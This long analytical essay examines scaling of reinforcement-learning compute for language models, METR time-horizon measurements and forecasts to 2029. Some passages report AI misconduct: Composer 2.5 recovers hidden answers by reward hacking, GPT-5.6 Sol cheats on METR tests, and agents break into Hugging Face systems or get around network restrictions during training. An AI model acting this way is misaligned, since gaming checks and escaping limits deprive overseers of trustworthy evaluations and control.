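OpenAI has said that o3 used ten times as much RL compute as o1, but has not disclosed the absolute amount for either. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, reported in January 2026 that OpenAI had built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. If so, 18 months of gains came entirely from post-training, which is all training after pretraining, including RL. RL compute would then be the main thing OpenAI scaled in that period.

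xAI came closer to publishing a share. Its launch video for Grok 4, in July 2025, included a chart of training compute, which Ord reads as showing about as much RL as pretraining.

DeepSeek has been more open about its compute. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 2.66 million GPU-hours for pretraining and 5,000 for post-training, or 0.2% as much. For R1, which DeepSeek built on V3, Epoch AI uses an estimate of 6 × 10²³ FLOP (single arithmetic operations) of RL, enough to generate about two trillion tokens. This estimate is about 20% of V3's pretraining compute and may be too high. R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, took about 100,000 GPU-hours of RL, or 4% of V3's pretraining hours, but R1 then had more RL of its own.

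DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (December 2025) that its post-training budget had exceeded 10% of its pretraining cost. It blamed the gap between open and closed models partly on too little post-training compute, so it evidently believed that closed companies were spending more.

Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI agents, has gone much further and is the clearest public case of RL compute catching up with pretraining. *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) reports 20 times as much RL as for the previous version, on the same pretrained model, and more compute for post-training than for pretraining the base model. If nearly all the post-training compute went to RL, the previous version's RL used at least about 5% as much compute as pretraining, and Cursor reached parity in a few months while only about doubling total training compute.

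Cursor built Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Cursor's launch graphic attributes about 85% of the model's total compute to Cursor's own training, according to Creeta's *Composer 2.5 hits near-frontier at 60 lower spend*. That is nearly six times the compute used to train the base model, but it includes further pretraining as well as RL.

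At the other extreme, some models learned to reason largely by imitation. Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra and Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning first trained on reasoning written by stronger models, which probably reduced the RL they needed. A reasoning model for Indian languages also used little RL. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists 763 GPU-hours for the RL run, compared with about 35,000 for extending the model's pretraining.

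| Model | Compute after pretraining, relative to pretraining | What the figure covers and where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning (2025) | under 0.01% | RL only; outside estimate from the number of training steps and an assumed length of answer |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 0.2% | All post-training; developer's GPU-hours |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (2025) | under 1% | RL only; outside conversion of Nvidia's GPU-hours |
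| Indian-language model (2026) | about 2% | RL only, against extended pretraining; developer's GPU-hours |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025) | over 10% | All post-training; developer's statement |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | about 20% | RL only; outside estimate in FLOP |
| Grok 4 (2025) | about 100% | RL only; Ord's reading of a launch chart |
| Composer 1.5 (2026) | over 100% | All post-training; developer's statement |
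| Composer 2.5 (2026) | up to about 570% | All of Cursor's own training; second-hand reading of a launch graphic |

RL's share of training compute also depends on whether it is measured in FLOP or GPU-hours. In an analysis of what companies spend on training, Epoch AI assumes that pretraining achieves 15% to 35% of a chip's theoretical speed and RL only 5% to 20%, because RL consists largely of generating text. At the midpoints of these ranges, RL takes twice as many GPU-hours per FLOP as pretraining. A developer that uses equal FLOP for both is therefore already using about two thirds of its training GPU-hours on RL.

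### Longer tasks mean fewer scored attempts

A given amount of RL compute allows less practice on long tasks than on short ones. Suppose a developer generates two trillion tokens, the estimated amount for R1, and the model makes 16 attempts at each task at 50 tokens a second.

| Tokens per attempt | Scored attempts | Different tasks | Time per attempt | Time for 1,000 updates in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
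| 10,000 | 200 million | 12.5 million | 3 minutes | 2 days |
| 100,000 | 20 million | 1.25 million | 33 minutes | 23 days |
| 1 million | 2 million | 125,000 | 5.6 hours | 231 days |

Cursor already trains on attempts of hundreds of thousands of tokens. The last column assumes that the developer waits for a batch of attempts to finish before each update, and ignores the time the model spends running code. If each attempt were a million tokens long, waiting for attempts to finish would by itself take most of the nine months that Epoch AI regards as the practical limit on the length of a training run.

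Developers avoid much of this wait by letting attempts and updates overlap. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that changes the model's weights even in the middle of an attempt. But the model then learns partly from what an older version of itself did, which can make training unstable. Longer attempts make the problem worse.

Longer horizons also reduce the number of attempts that a given amount of compute allows. If tokens grow in proportion to task length and horizons double every four months, attempts at horizon-length tasks become eight times longer in a year. With RL compute growing fourfold a year, the number of scored attempts would halve every year. If horizons doubled every seven months instead, the number would rise by about a fifth each year.

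Training for reliability needs even more attempts because a model learns less from predictable results, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative article. At a 99% success rate, a pass or fail carries at most 0.08 bits of information, compared with at most one bit at 50%, so a developer would need about 12 times as many attempts to give the model the same amount of information. This might slow growth in horizons at high success rates more than growth in the 50% horizon.

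Cursor tries to teach a model more from each attempt by giving feedback on individual turns. If a model calls a tool that doesn't exist, gets an error and then makes hundreds of valid calls, the final score hardly reflects the mistake. Cursor inserts a hint where the mistake happened, such as a list of the available tools, and records how the hint changes the probabilities of the model's next words. It then trains the model to match those probabilities on that turn without the hint. *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes using this method for coding style and communication as well as tool errors. The method works only where the developer knows what the model should have done, which is easier to determine for a missing tool than for a bad plan.

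Better model designs also reduce the compute needed for long attempts. With a million tokens in context, DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs 27% as much compute per token as DeepSeek-V3.2, according to Hugging Face's post *DeepSeek-V4*. The same compute would therefore allow attempts almost four times as long. If horizons doubled every four months, they would use up that gain in about eight months.

### Building tasks that a program can score

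A developer that scales RL also needs to find more tasks or reuse the ones it has. Cursor's model never trains on the same task twice. Under that rule, the run in the example would use 1.25 million tasks at 100,000 tokens per attempt. For comparison, DeepSeek generated 85,000 prompts in about 1,800 environments to train V3.2 as an agent. Longer attempts use up tasks more slowly, but each long task takes more work to build and check.

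Companies are spending heavily on reinforcement-learning (RL) environments. For *An FAQ on Reinforcement Learning Environments*, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI companies and at start-ups that build these environments. They cite a September 2025 report by The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. The first environments were for mathematics and coding, and the number for office tasks, such as filing reports and editing spreadsheets, is growing fast. Interviewees found it hard to maintain quality as more people built tasks.

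AI systems can build some of the tasks and environments used for reinforcement learning. Cursor's Composer 2.5 trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2, partly because the model came to solve most of its training problems and needed harder ones. In one method, an agent removes a feature from a working program that has many tests, leaving the rest of the program running. The new task is to rebuild the feature, and the original tests score the result. Cursor also has earlier versions of Composer set up environments and verify that they run. In software, the number of tasks looks unlikely to be the tightest limit on scaling reinforcement learning.

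Their quality is a bigger concern, because models find ways to score well without doing the task. Barber and Denain's interviewees ranked this problem, known as reward hacking, among their main worries. In one of Cursor's feature-removal tasks, Composer 2.5 found a leftover cache file, worked out its format and recovered the definition of the deleted function. In another, it decompiled Java code to reconstruct an outside library's interface. Cursor caught both cases with monitoring tools.

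A shortcut that nobody catches counts as a success, so RL makes the model more likely to take it again. More compute then raises the model's score but teaches it little about the work. Stronger models also find subtler shortcuts, so developers have to check more carefully as they scale. Cursor doesn't report what share of its tasks allow such shortcuts, and without such figures, outsiders can't tell how much RL compute companies waste.

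### Work that is hard to check

Ord expects RL to teach narrow skills, partly because earlier game-playing systems learned narrow ones. DeepMind hoped its Atari agents would use what they learned in one game to play others, but training on one game usually made the next harder to learn. Its Go program was far better than any human at Go but could not have beaten a child at noughts and crosses. Language models, however, start RL with broad knowledge from pretraining, which those earlier systems lacked.

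DeepSeek's methods suggest that developers still need to spend RL compute on each field they want to improve. For V3.2, DeepSeek trained a separate specialist with large amounts of RL in each of six fields, including mathematics, programming and searching for information. The specialists then produced training data for a single model. DeepSeek gave that model a final round of RL on all the fields at once, because models trained on them in sequence tend to forget earlier skills.

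Some also claim that skills have carried over without training. SemiAnalysis gave the example in June 2025 of working out where a photograph was taken, which it said developers had not explicitly trained. But reasoning models have shown hardly any advantage on GeoBench, which tests that skill.

Developers can extend RL to tasks that no program can check, but the reward signal is less reliable. For general requests, DeepSeek has a second model grade each answer against a list of criteria written for that prompt. Cursor runs RL on versions of Composer that its customers are already using. The trained model can learn to exploit a grading model's mistakes, and customers' reactions probably arrive more slowly than test results.

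Even in software, the automatic scores may overstate progress. Cursor compared tasks from its engineers' sessions with two public SWE-bench tests. The engineers' tasks typically required changing 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 for the public ones. Their instructions were also much shorter and left more to interpretation. On SWE-bench Verified, Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 73.3%, close to GPT-5's 74.9%, although the two are further apart on broader tests. Cursor has an interest in this comparison because it sells a product that it evaluates on its own private benchmark. Still, its description of the public tests agrees with METR's finding that agents do worse when people judge the whole result.

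### How fast total training compute can grow

If a developer at parity keeps RL's share of training compute constant, its RL compute grows at the same rate as its total training compute. The table uses three growth rates based on Epoch AI's estimates: 5x a year if the past trend continues, 3.6x once training runs stop getting longer, and 2.5x if companies' compute can grow only as fast as the supply of AI chips.

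| Growth of training compute per year | Time for a tenfold increase in RL compute | Increase over three years |
|---|---|---|
| 5x | 17 months | 125x |
| 3.6x | 22 months | 47x |
| 2.5x | 30 months | 16x |

By comparison, OpenAI took four months to go from o1 to o3. The two lower rates seem more realistic for 2027 to 2029, and they leave room to scale RL by another one to two orders of magnitude. Spending the whole training budget on RL would add at most another doubling.

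Leading AI companies can increase their compute faster than the world's supply grows for a while, because they use only part of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Together with Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta, it probably used less than half. If the five used just under half, and their compute grew fourfold a year while the world's grew 2.5-fold, they would need all of it within about a year and a half. If they used a third, it would take a little over two years. Their growth would have to slow well before then, since other companies want chips too.

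The biggest data centres could support larger RL runs than any publicly known. For its next model, Cursor is working with SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, and plans to use the Colossus 2 data centre, which it describes as having the equivalent of a million Nvidia H100 chips. An H100 can theoretically perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If RL ran at 5% to 20% of that speed, as Epoch AI assumes, using all of the chips for 90 days would take between 4 × 10²⁶ and 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, roughly 650 to 2,600 times the estimate for DeepSeek-R1.

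Power makes further scaling harder. In September 2026, Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2 first among operating data centres, at about 946 megawatts. A site with ten times the compute and the same chips would need about 9.5 gigawatts, roughly the output of nine or ten large nuclear reactors. More efficient chips would reduce that.

After building two generations of models on Kimi K2.5, Cursor is training the next one from scratch with ten times as much total compute, rather than putting all the extra compute into RL. An experiment in its Composer 2 report may help explain this choice. Cursor gave three versions of a small model different amounts of extra pretraining on code, then the same RL run. The versions that predicted code better after pretraining also scored higher after RL. If this holds at larger scale, a developer past parity gets more from RL by also putting compute into pretraining, which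 leaves less compute for RL.

Investors appear willing to fund further growth. In successive reports, OpenAI's projected compute spending through 2030 rose from about $600 billion to $750 billion and then $856 billion. That is an increase of about 43%, and the totals cover much more than training. A company whose compute grows fourfold a year adds 43% in about three months. The revisions therefore make continued growth more likely, but add little to the amount of RL that developers can do by 2030.

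### The safety pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test of their hacking skills. METR investigated in August and concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test's scorer worked. OpenAI then paused RL training meant for its products for two weeks. It also held back its largest planned RL run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

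OpenAI paused training again in September, this time more broadly. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent in a training run had got around network restrictions and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, along with other training and tool use by its most capable models. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

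Short pauses reduce a company's compute only slightly. If compute grows fourfold a year, two weeks of growth adds about 5%, and the company still has its chips when it restarts. A three-month pause would leave it with about 30% less compute than it would otherwise have had, unless it could put the idle chips to other use.

Lasting restrictions would matter more. Long, realistic tasks often require an agent to use the internet, install software and work for hours without supervision, and these freedoms also make an escape or an attack more likely. If companies keep their agents in tightly closed environments, they may have to train on less realistic tasks. If they monitor every long attempt closely, each one costs more. OpenAI's second pause came less than a month after it restarted its largest run, so its first round of safeguards was not enough.

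## Whether horizon growth slowed in 2026

If cheap increases in RL compute caused the fast growth of 2024 and 2025, horizon growth should have begun to slow once companies used as much compute for RL as for pretraining. Grok 4 and Composer 1.5 suggest that some companies reached that point between mid-2025 and early 2026. But broad benchmark scores kept rising about as fast as before through September 2026. METR's 50% horizon can't settle whether growth slowed, because early in 2026 leading models became too capable for METR's tasks to measure. The best evidence for a slowdown comes from OpenAI's records of its own research work.

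### Forecasts that 2026 could test

Several forecasters made predictions that the 2026 data can test:

- In 2025 Epoch AI expected RL compute to reach the scale of the largest training runs by 2026, if it started near DeepSeek-R1's level and kept growing tenfold every three to five months. Progress might slow after that.
- In August 2025 Greenblatt expected horizons to double about every 170 days over the next two years.
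- In late 2025 Ord expected room for perhaps one or two more tenfold increases in RL compute before cheap scaling ended.
- In early 2026 the LessWrong contributor expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027.
- Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the longest 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Her 20th and 80th percentiles were 15 and 40 hours, according to Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.
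- In 2025 the AI Futures Project published a fast scenario, *AI 2027*, in which models could do tasks that take people months by late 2026, as Naam describes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

### METR's readings

The table compares METR's 2026 measurements with horizons extrapolated from its three published trends, starting from Claude Opus 4.5's 4.9 hours in November 2025. The figures for the two Opus models come from METR's data file, as reproduced in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

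| Model | 50% horizon | Interval | Doubling every 196 days | Every 131 days | Every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours | 5.3 to 60.6 hours | 6.4 hours | 7.3 hours | 8.9 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (March 2026) | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours | 7.5 hours | 9.3 hours | 12.7 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | 11.3, 71 or over 270 hours | – | 10.4 hours | 15 hours | 26 hours |

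Taken at face value, the first two readings show growth speeding up. The horizon doubled in under two months between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and about every 2.3 months between Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview. But the interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide that the doubling time could be anything from three weeks to almost two years, and the interval includes the predictions of all three trends.

The slowest trend is harder to reconcile with Mythos Preview, because it predicts 7.5 hours, just below that model's interval. But Opus 4.5's reading is also uncertain, with an interval of 2.7 to 10.4 hours. If its true horizon was 5.5 hours instead of 4.9, the slowest trend would reach 8.5 hours by March. The readings are therefore consistent with both fast and slow growth, though they fit fast growth better.

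Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro came out in the same month as Opus 4.6 but had a horizon of only about six hours, so the February jump came from one company. Horizon estimates have always been too imprecise for reliable comparisons over a few months. The forum post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* points out that the confidence intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although Sonnet came out 15 months later and was obviously more capable.

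### The March correction

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected what it called a "regularization mistake". Regularisation penalises extreme parameter values when fitting a curve. If the penalty on METR's logistic curve is too strong, the curve is too flat. For a model that succeeds on most tasks in the suite, a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length and 80% at a shorter one.

The changes to Opus 4.5's figures fit this explanation. Its 50% horizon fell from 320 minutes to about 294, while its 80% horizon rose from about 42 minutes to 49, which corresponds to an increase in the slope β from about 0.68 to 0.77. The correction reduced the apparent growth at the frontier, but an 8% drop in one model's 50% horizon is small compared with intervals that span a factor of four or more.

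### Why the task suite ran out

To estimate a model's 50% horizon, METR needs tasks that the model usually completes and tasks that it usually fails. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so METR could set a lower bound on its ability but only a loose upper bound (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*).

Only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite take a person 16 hours or more. METR built the suite when models could do only far shorter tasks, and according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks behind the original horizons mostly took people eight hours or less. Long tasks are also expensive to time. If three professionals each spend 16 hours on a task, METR pays for 48 hours of skilled work to get one time estimate, and more if any of them fail to finish.

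METR runs each task six times, so a model makes 30 attempts at the five tasks that are 16 hours or longer. If a model learns to do one more of the five reliably, its success rate on them rises by 20 points. On a curve with a slope of 0.77, going from 40% to 60% corresponds to a horizon almost three times as long. METR fits one curve to all the tasks, so the shorter ones dampen this effect, but they provide little information about a model that already completes nearly all of them.

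### GPT-5.6 Sol and cheating

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR (2026) had tested with its standard agent set-up. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, Sol's trial submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

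The three estimates of Sol's horizon differ only in how METR treats attempts in which it cheated. METR presumably got 11.3 hours by counting them as failures and over 270 hours by counting them as successes. Neither method is right, because a model that cheats on a task hasn't solved it but might have been able to do so honestly. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, METR considers none of the estimates reliable but believes Sol is not far above the other leading models.

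If RL teaches later models to cheat more, measured horizons will depend increasingly on how well METR detects cheating. METR notes that the wording of its instructions to the model can also affect the cheating rate.

### METR's tests since the summer

When Metavert copied the data from METR's time-horizon page in October, the page had no entries after 8 May. It was missing several strong models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks suited to AI research, including a low-budget version of the NanoGPT contest and a test of reasoning about conceptual arguments.

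Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on 20 November 2026. It adds tasks that take people far longer than those in the old suite, and others that are more open-ended. Models are still improving exponentially on tasks that a program can check, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article.

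Models did much worse on tasks that require judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. One would expect this gap if RL drove the gains, but weak results at one point in time don't show that judgement is improving more slowly.

Continued exponential growth doesn't rule out a slowdown, because growth is still exponential when horizons double only every seven months. Changing the tasks can also change the measured growth rate, as happened when METR enlarged its task suite in January.

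### Horizons at 80% success

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, disputed in May that Mythos Preview had broken METR's chart. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he argued that METR's task suite still had plenty of room to measure longer horizons at 80% success. He meant this as a reason for calm, but it also makes the 80% horizon a better test of whether growth slowed.

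METR's 80% horizon was 49 minutes for Opus 4.5, 66 minutes for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 70 minutes for Opus 4.6. For Mythos Preview it was about four hours, on Naam's reading of METR's chart. That is well above the range METR's trends would have given by March starting from Opus 4.5, from about 75 minutes on the slowest trend to about 127 on the fastest.

The 80% horizon grew about 16-fold in the 13 months after February 2025, when Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. It would have grown about fourfold at a seven-month doubling time. This counts against the view of one commenter on *METR Time Horizons*, who saw the 80% horizon returning to its old slope after o3. Over a longer run of models, the UK AI Security Institute calculated in May 2026 that METR's 80% horizon had been doubling every 4.2 months.

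Mythos Preview also reversed much of the widening between the 50% and 80% horizons. The 50% horizon was about ten times the 80% horizon for Opus 4.6, but only about four times for Mythos Preview, if its 50% horizon was 16 hours. That fits METR's finding that a few failures on very easy tasks had exaggerated the gap for Opus 4.6. Still, the interval for Opus 4.6's 80% horizon runs from 27 to 170 minutes, and a jump by one model is weak evidence of a new trend.

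### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI, which unlike METR's horizons doesn't depend on one set of tasks, shows no slowdown. Epoch AI scores OpenAI's GPT-5 (released August 2025) at 150 and GPT-6 Astra (released September 2026) at 167, a rise of about 16 points a year. With data to December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the index had risen about 15 points a year since early 2024. With data to September 2026, it estimated 14 points a year since September 2024.

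Naam notes that among the models METR has measured, the 80% horizon has doubled with each additional five ECI points. At 14 to 16 points a year, it would double about every four months. A return to a seven-month doubling would correspond to about nine points a year, and at that rate GPT-6 Astra would have scored about 159.

This conversion is less reliable than the index itself, because it is based on models whose horizons METR could measure, and newer models are beyond that range. Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, similarly extrapolated from Anthropic's internal capability index to estimate that the strongest models can do tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Like METR's suite, the ECI leans towards work with checkable answers.

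According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's estimate that Anthropic has roughly doubled its pace draws on three internal models stronger than any publicly released model. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the results from public models alone could also be explained by a single jump in progress at Mythos, with progress otherwise continuing at the old rate. The internal models' scores are hard to reconcile with that explanation, but outsiders can't check them.

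### Hacking tasks and answers without a chain of thought

The UK government's AI Security Institute estimates time horizons for hacking tasks. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), it found that the newest models' horizons were above its earlier trend. Hacking suits RL well because a program can easily check whether an attack worked. These horizons also depend on how much inference compute the testers allow, because models keep doing better at hacking as their token budgets grow, even when they are already very large.

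Measuring the length of task a model can do without writing a chain of thought removes most of that dependence. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the model's 50% horizon on this measure at probably 15 to 40 minutes. Using data up to April 2026, the same group had forecast that such horizons would pass seven minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. The UK AI Security Institute estimated 30 minutes for the same model on mathematics alone.

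Astra improved this much without any visible reasoning, so users don't pay for extra tokens to get the gain. This matters for Ord's argument that users pay for most of RL's gains through longer answers. Astra did especially well on tasks that require several reasoning steps in sequence, such as chains of look-ups. The result can't be credited to RL in particular, since OpenAI may also have changed the model's size, design or pretraining. Astra scored close to the test's maximum, which is why the horizon estimate ranges from eight minutes to an hour.

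### Research tasks at OpenAI

In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimates how often its agents complete real research tasks without help, grouped by how long the tasks would take a person. The estimates cover March to October 2026, a period for which METR has few usable measurements. The last two rows of the table come from fitting METR's logistic curve to OpenAI's two success rates, using 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middle of each group.

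| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 50 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

On this fit, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, which is slower than METR's recent trends but faster than its long-run trend. The 80% horizon hardly changed. Agents became much better at long tasks they used to fail, but not much more dependable.

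Naam reached a similar conclusion. In September he read an earlier version of the series as flat at 80% success. In November he found that the 80% horizon had grown far more slowly from June to October than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. He estimates the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes, after raising OpenAI's success rates to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks and faulty tools. A single set of figures from Google gives about nine minutes. Horizons that analysts infer from ECI scores are 33 and 41 times as long.

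Most of that difference in level is irrelevant to growth. OpenAI's tasks are messier than METR's, and its researchers know their own code, while METR times newcomers, who can take many times as long. If the ratio of newcomers' times to researchers' times stays constant, using the researchers' times shortens every horizon by the same factor and leaves the doubling time unchanged.

The slow growth at 80% is harder to dismiss, but the estimate is sensitive to small changes in the data. The fit extrapolates from tasks of two to eight hours to a quarter of an hour. If the October success rate on the shorter tasks were 48% instead of 46%, the implied 80% horizon would be 26 minutes instead of 16, a doubling in seven months.

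A change in what researchers delegate could also hide progress. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running models. If researchers moved from an even split between the two to 30% monitoring and 70% coding, the overall success rate would fall from 52% to 41% even if the agents stayed the same. Researchers seem to be delegating more, as the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day in October, at list prices, 62% more than in September.

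### How the forecasts have fared

Greenblatt's forecast doubling time of 170 days looks too long. GPT-5's horizon was about three and a half hours on METR's larger suite, so his rate implies a little over eight hours by March 2026, just below the bottom of the interval for Mythos Preview. His rate also implies a gain of about 11 ECI points a year, but the index has gained 14 to 16. Only OpenAI's 50% figures are close to his forecast, with a doubling time of about 150 days.

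Cotra's forecast was probably too low as well. She called it much too conservative in March, when Opus 4.6 had reached 12 hours only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Todd's estimate of 30 to 40 hours, which is an extrapolation, is above her median of 24 but within her range. *AI 2027*'s forecast was too high. Even Todd's figure is far short of tasks that take months, since a working month is about 170 hours.

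Epoch AI's forecast about compute held for Cursor and, if Ord read xAI's chart correctly, for xAI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google haven't published RL's share, so outsiders can't tell whether these companies have used up the cheap increases in RL compute, or judge Ord's forecast of one or two more. If they have used them up, capabilities kept growing quickly anyway, which would support the view that better algorithms and AI research drive the growth. Otherwise, the slowdown may still come.

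The LessWrong contributor's forecast therefore remains open until the end of 2027. If growth returned to the old trend that year, ECI would rise by about nine points instead of 14 to 16. That difference should be visible even if METR's suite runs out of long tasks again.

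## What the views imply for task horizons through 2029

A difference of a few months in doubling time leads to very different task horizons by the end of 2029. The paths below all start from a 50% horizon of 16 hours in April 2026 and run for 44 months, to December 2029. The starting figure comes from METR's estimate of "at least 16 hours" for Claude Mythos Preview, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours.

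### Four paths to December 2029

A path with a constant doubling time of D months multiplies the horizon by 2^(44/D). Three of the paths are constant:

- **Four months.** This is roughly the pace Anthropic reports, and the view that fast growth can continue extends it to 2029.
- **Seven months.** This is the long-run trend, to which horizons return on the catch-up view once RL compute can grow only as fast as total training compute.
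- **Twelve months.** This is a stand-in for Ord's view. His argument implies slower growth after the cheap increases in RL compute end, but doesn't by itself give a doubling time. On the ratio that Whitfill and colleagues estimated between horizon growth and compute growth, 12 months is also what compute growth of about 2.2x a year would produce.

The mixed path adds a compute slowdown to the catch-up view. Horizons double every four months to the end of 2026, every seven months in 2027 and every 14 months in 2028 and 2029. That gives 8/4 + 12/7 + 24/14, or about 5.4 doublings. In the table, a work-year is 2,000 hours, a work-month is 167 and a work-week is 40.

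| Path | Doublings | Growth | From 16 hours | From 8.5 hours | From 55 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four months | 11 | 2,048x | 33,000 hours (16 work-years) | 17,000 hours (8.7 work-years) | 113,000 hours (56 work-years) |
| Seven months | 6.3 | 78x | 1,250 hours (7.5 work-months) | 660 hours (4 work-months) | 4,300 hours (2.1 work-years) |
| Twelve months | 3.7 | 13x | 200 hours (1.2 work-months) | 110 hours (2.7 work-weeks) | 700 hours (4.2 work-months) |
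| Mixed | 5.4 | 43x | 690 hours (4.1 work-months) | 370 hours (2.2 work-months) | 2,400 hours (1.2 work-years) |

The doubling time matters far more than the starting point. From the same starting point, the fastest constant doubling time gives a horizon in December 2029 about 160 times as long as the slowest does. The ends of METR's interval for the starting horizon, 8.5 and 55 hours, differ by a factor of 6.5. That factor still equals 2.7 doublings, which take 11 months at the fastest pace and 32 months at the slowest. A 12-month doubling time from 55 hours ends slightly above a seven-month doubling time from 8.5 hours, so a 700-hour horizon measured in December 2029 would fit either path.

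Errors in METR's human timings also affect the level of the time horizons more than their growth rate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a LessWrong post, estimates how uncertainty about the time people take on tasks affects the horizons. Every variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Even a 10% longer doubling time, 4.4 months instead of four, would roughly halve the fast path's horizon after 44 months, from 33,000 hours to 16,000.

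The four-month path passes one work-month around the end of May 2027, the mixed path in October 2027, the seven-month path in spring 2028, and the 12-month path in late summer 2029. The mixed path stays ahead of the seven-month path until December 2028, when both reach about 380 hours, and then falls behind it. Strong results in 2027 would therefore not rule out much slower growth in 2029.

### Projecting horizons from OpenAI's spending plans

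The seven-month path assumes that total compute keeps growing about fourfold a year, but OpenAI's own plans imply slower growth. Whitfill and colleagues used a September 2025 projection, which The Information reported under a headline citing a $350 billion computing cost. Later reports put the projected total through 2030 higher, at $856 billion.

A total doesn't fix a growth rate. If it covers the five years from 2026 to 2030 and spending grows by a constant factor g each year, then

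total = S × (1 + g + g² + g³ + g⁴)

where S is spending in 2026. Tripling every year, which is about OpenAI's pace in late 2026, would fit within $856 billion only if the company spent $7 billion in 2026, an implausibly small sum. The table works through two slower rates. It adds the 49% a year by which a dollar's worth of chip performance improves, and then applies the ratio from the 2025 model, in which the logarithm of the horizon grows 0.89 times as fast as that of compute.

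| Growth of spending per year | Spending in 2026 | Growth of compute per year | Doubling time of horizon | One work-month reached | Horizon in December 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | $28 billion | 3.0x | 8.6 months | September 2028 | 550 hours |
| 1.5x | $65 billion | 2.2x | 11.7 months | summer 2029 | 220 hours |

The 2025 forecast put the one-month horizon in 2033. The update brings it forward by about four years, to roughly where the trend without a slowdown had placed it. Part of the shift comes from a higher starting point, since that trend implies a horizon of roughly four hours in April 2026 and METR measured 16. Starting from four hours, the horizon would reach one month between early 2030 and mid-2031 at the growth rates in the table. Higher spending therefore accounts for two to three years of the shift, and the higher starting point for the rest.

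These dates are probably somewhat early. The $856 billion includes compute for serving users, but the model counts only R&D compute. R&D compute will grow more slowly than the total if inference takes a rising share. Spending is also growing faster now than either row assumes, so it would have to slow more sharply later to stay within the total. That would make the one-month horizon arrive sooner and lower the figure for 2029.

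The table treats the higher starting point as a one-time gain, after which horizons return to the model's old growth rate. If RL has permanently raised the return on compute, the table's dates are too late. The version of the model with diminishing returns already looks too pessimistic, because it reaches a one-week horizon around 2035, while all four paths from 16 hours reach one week by August 2027.

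### When long tasks become affordable

A record horizon describes what a model can do at some price. Suppose a model first succeeds in half its attempts at one-month tasks, each attempt costs $100,000, and failures are easy to spot. Each success then costs $200,000 on average. A person paid $120 an hour, the rate Ord used for a software engineer, would cost about $20,000 for the month.

The price has to fall tenfold to match the human price. Epoch AI's rough range is that the cost of a given ability falls 5x to 10x a year, so this would take 12 to 17 months. On the seven-month path, one-month tasks would then match the human price between spring and autumn 2029, instead of in spring 2028. On the 12-month path, they would match it in the second half of 2030 at the earliest.

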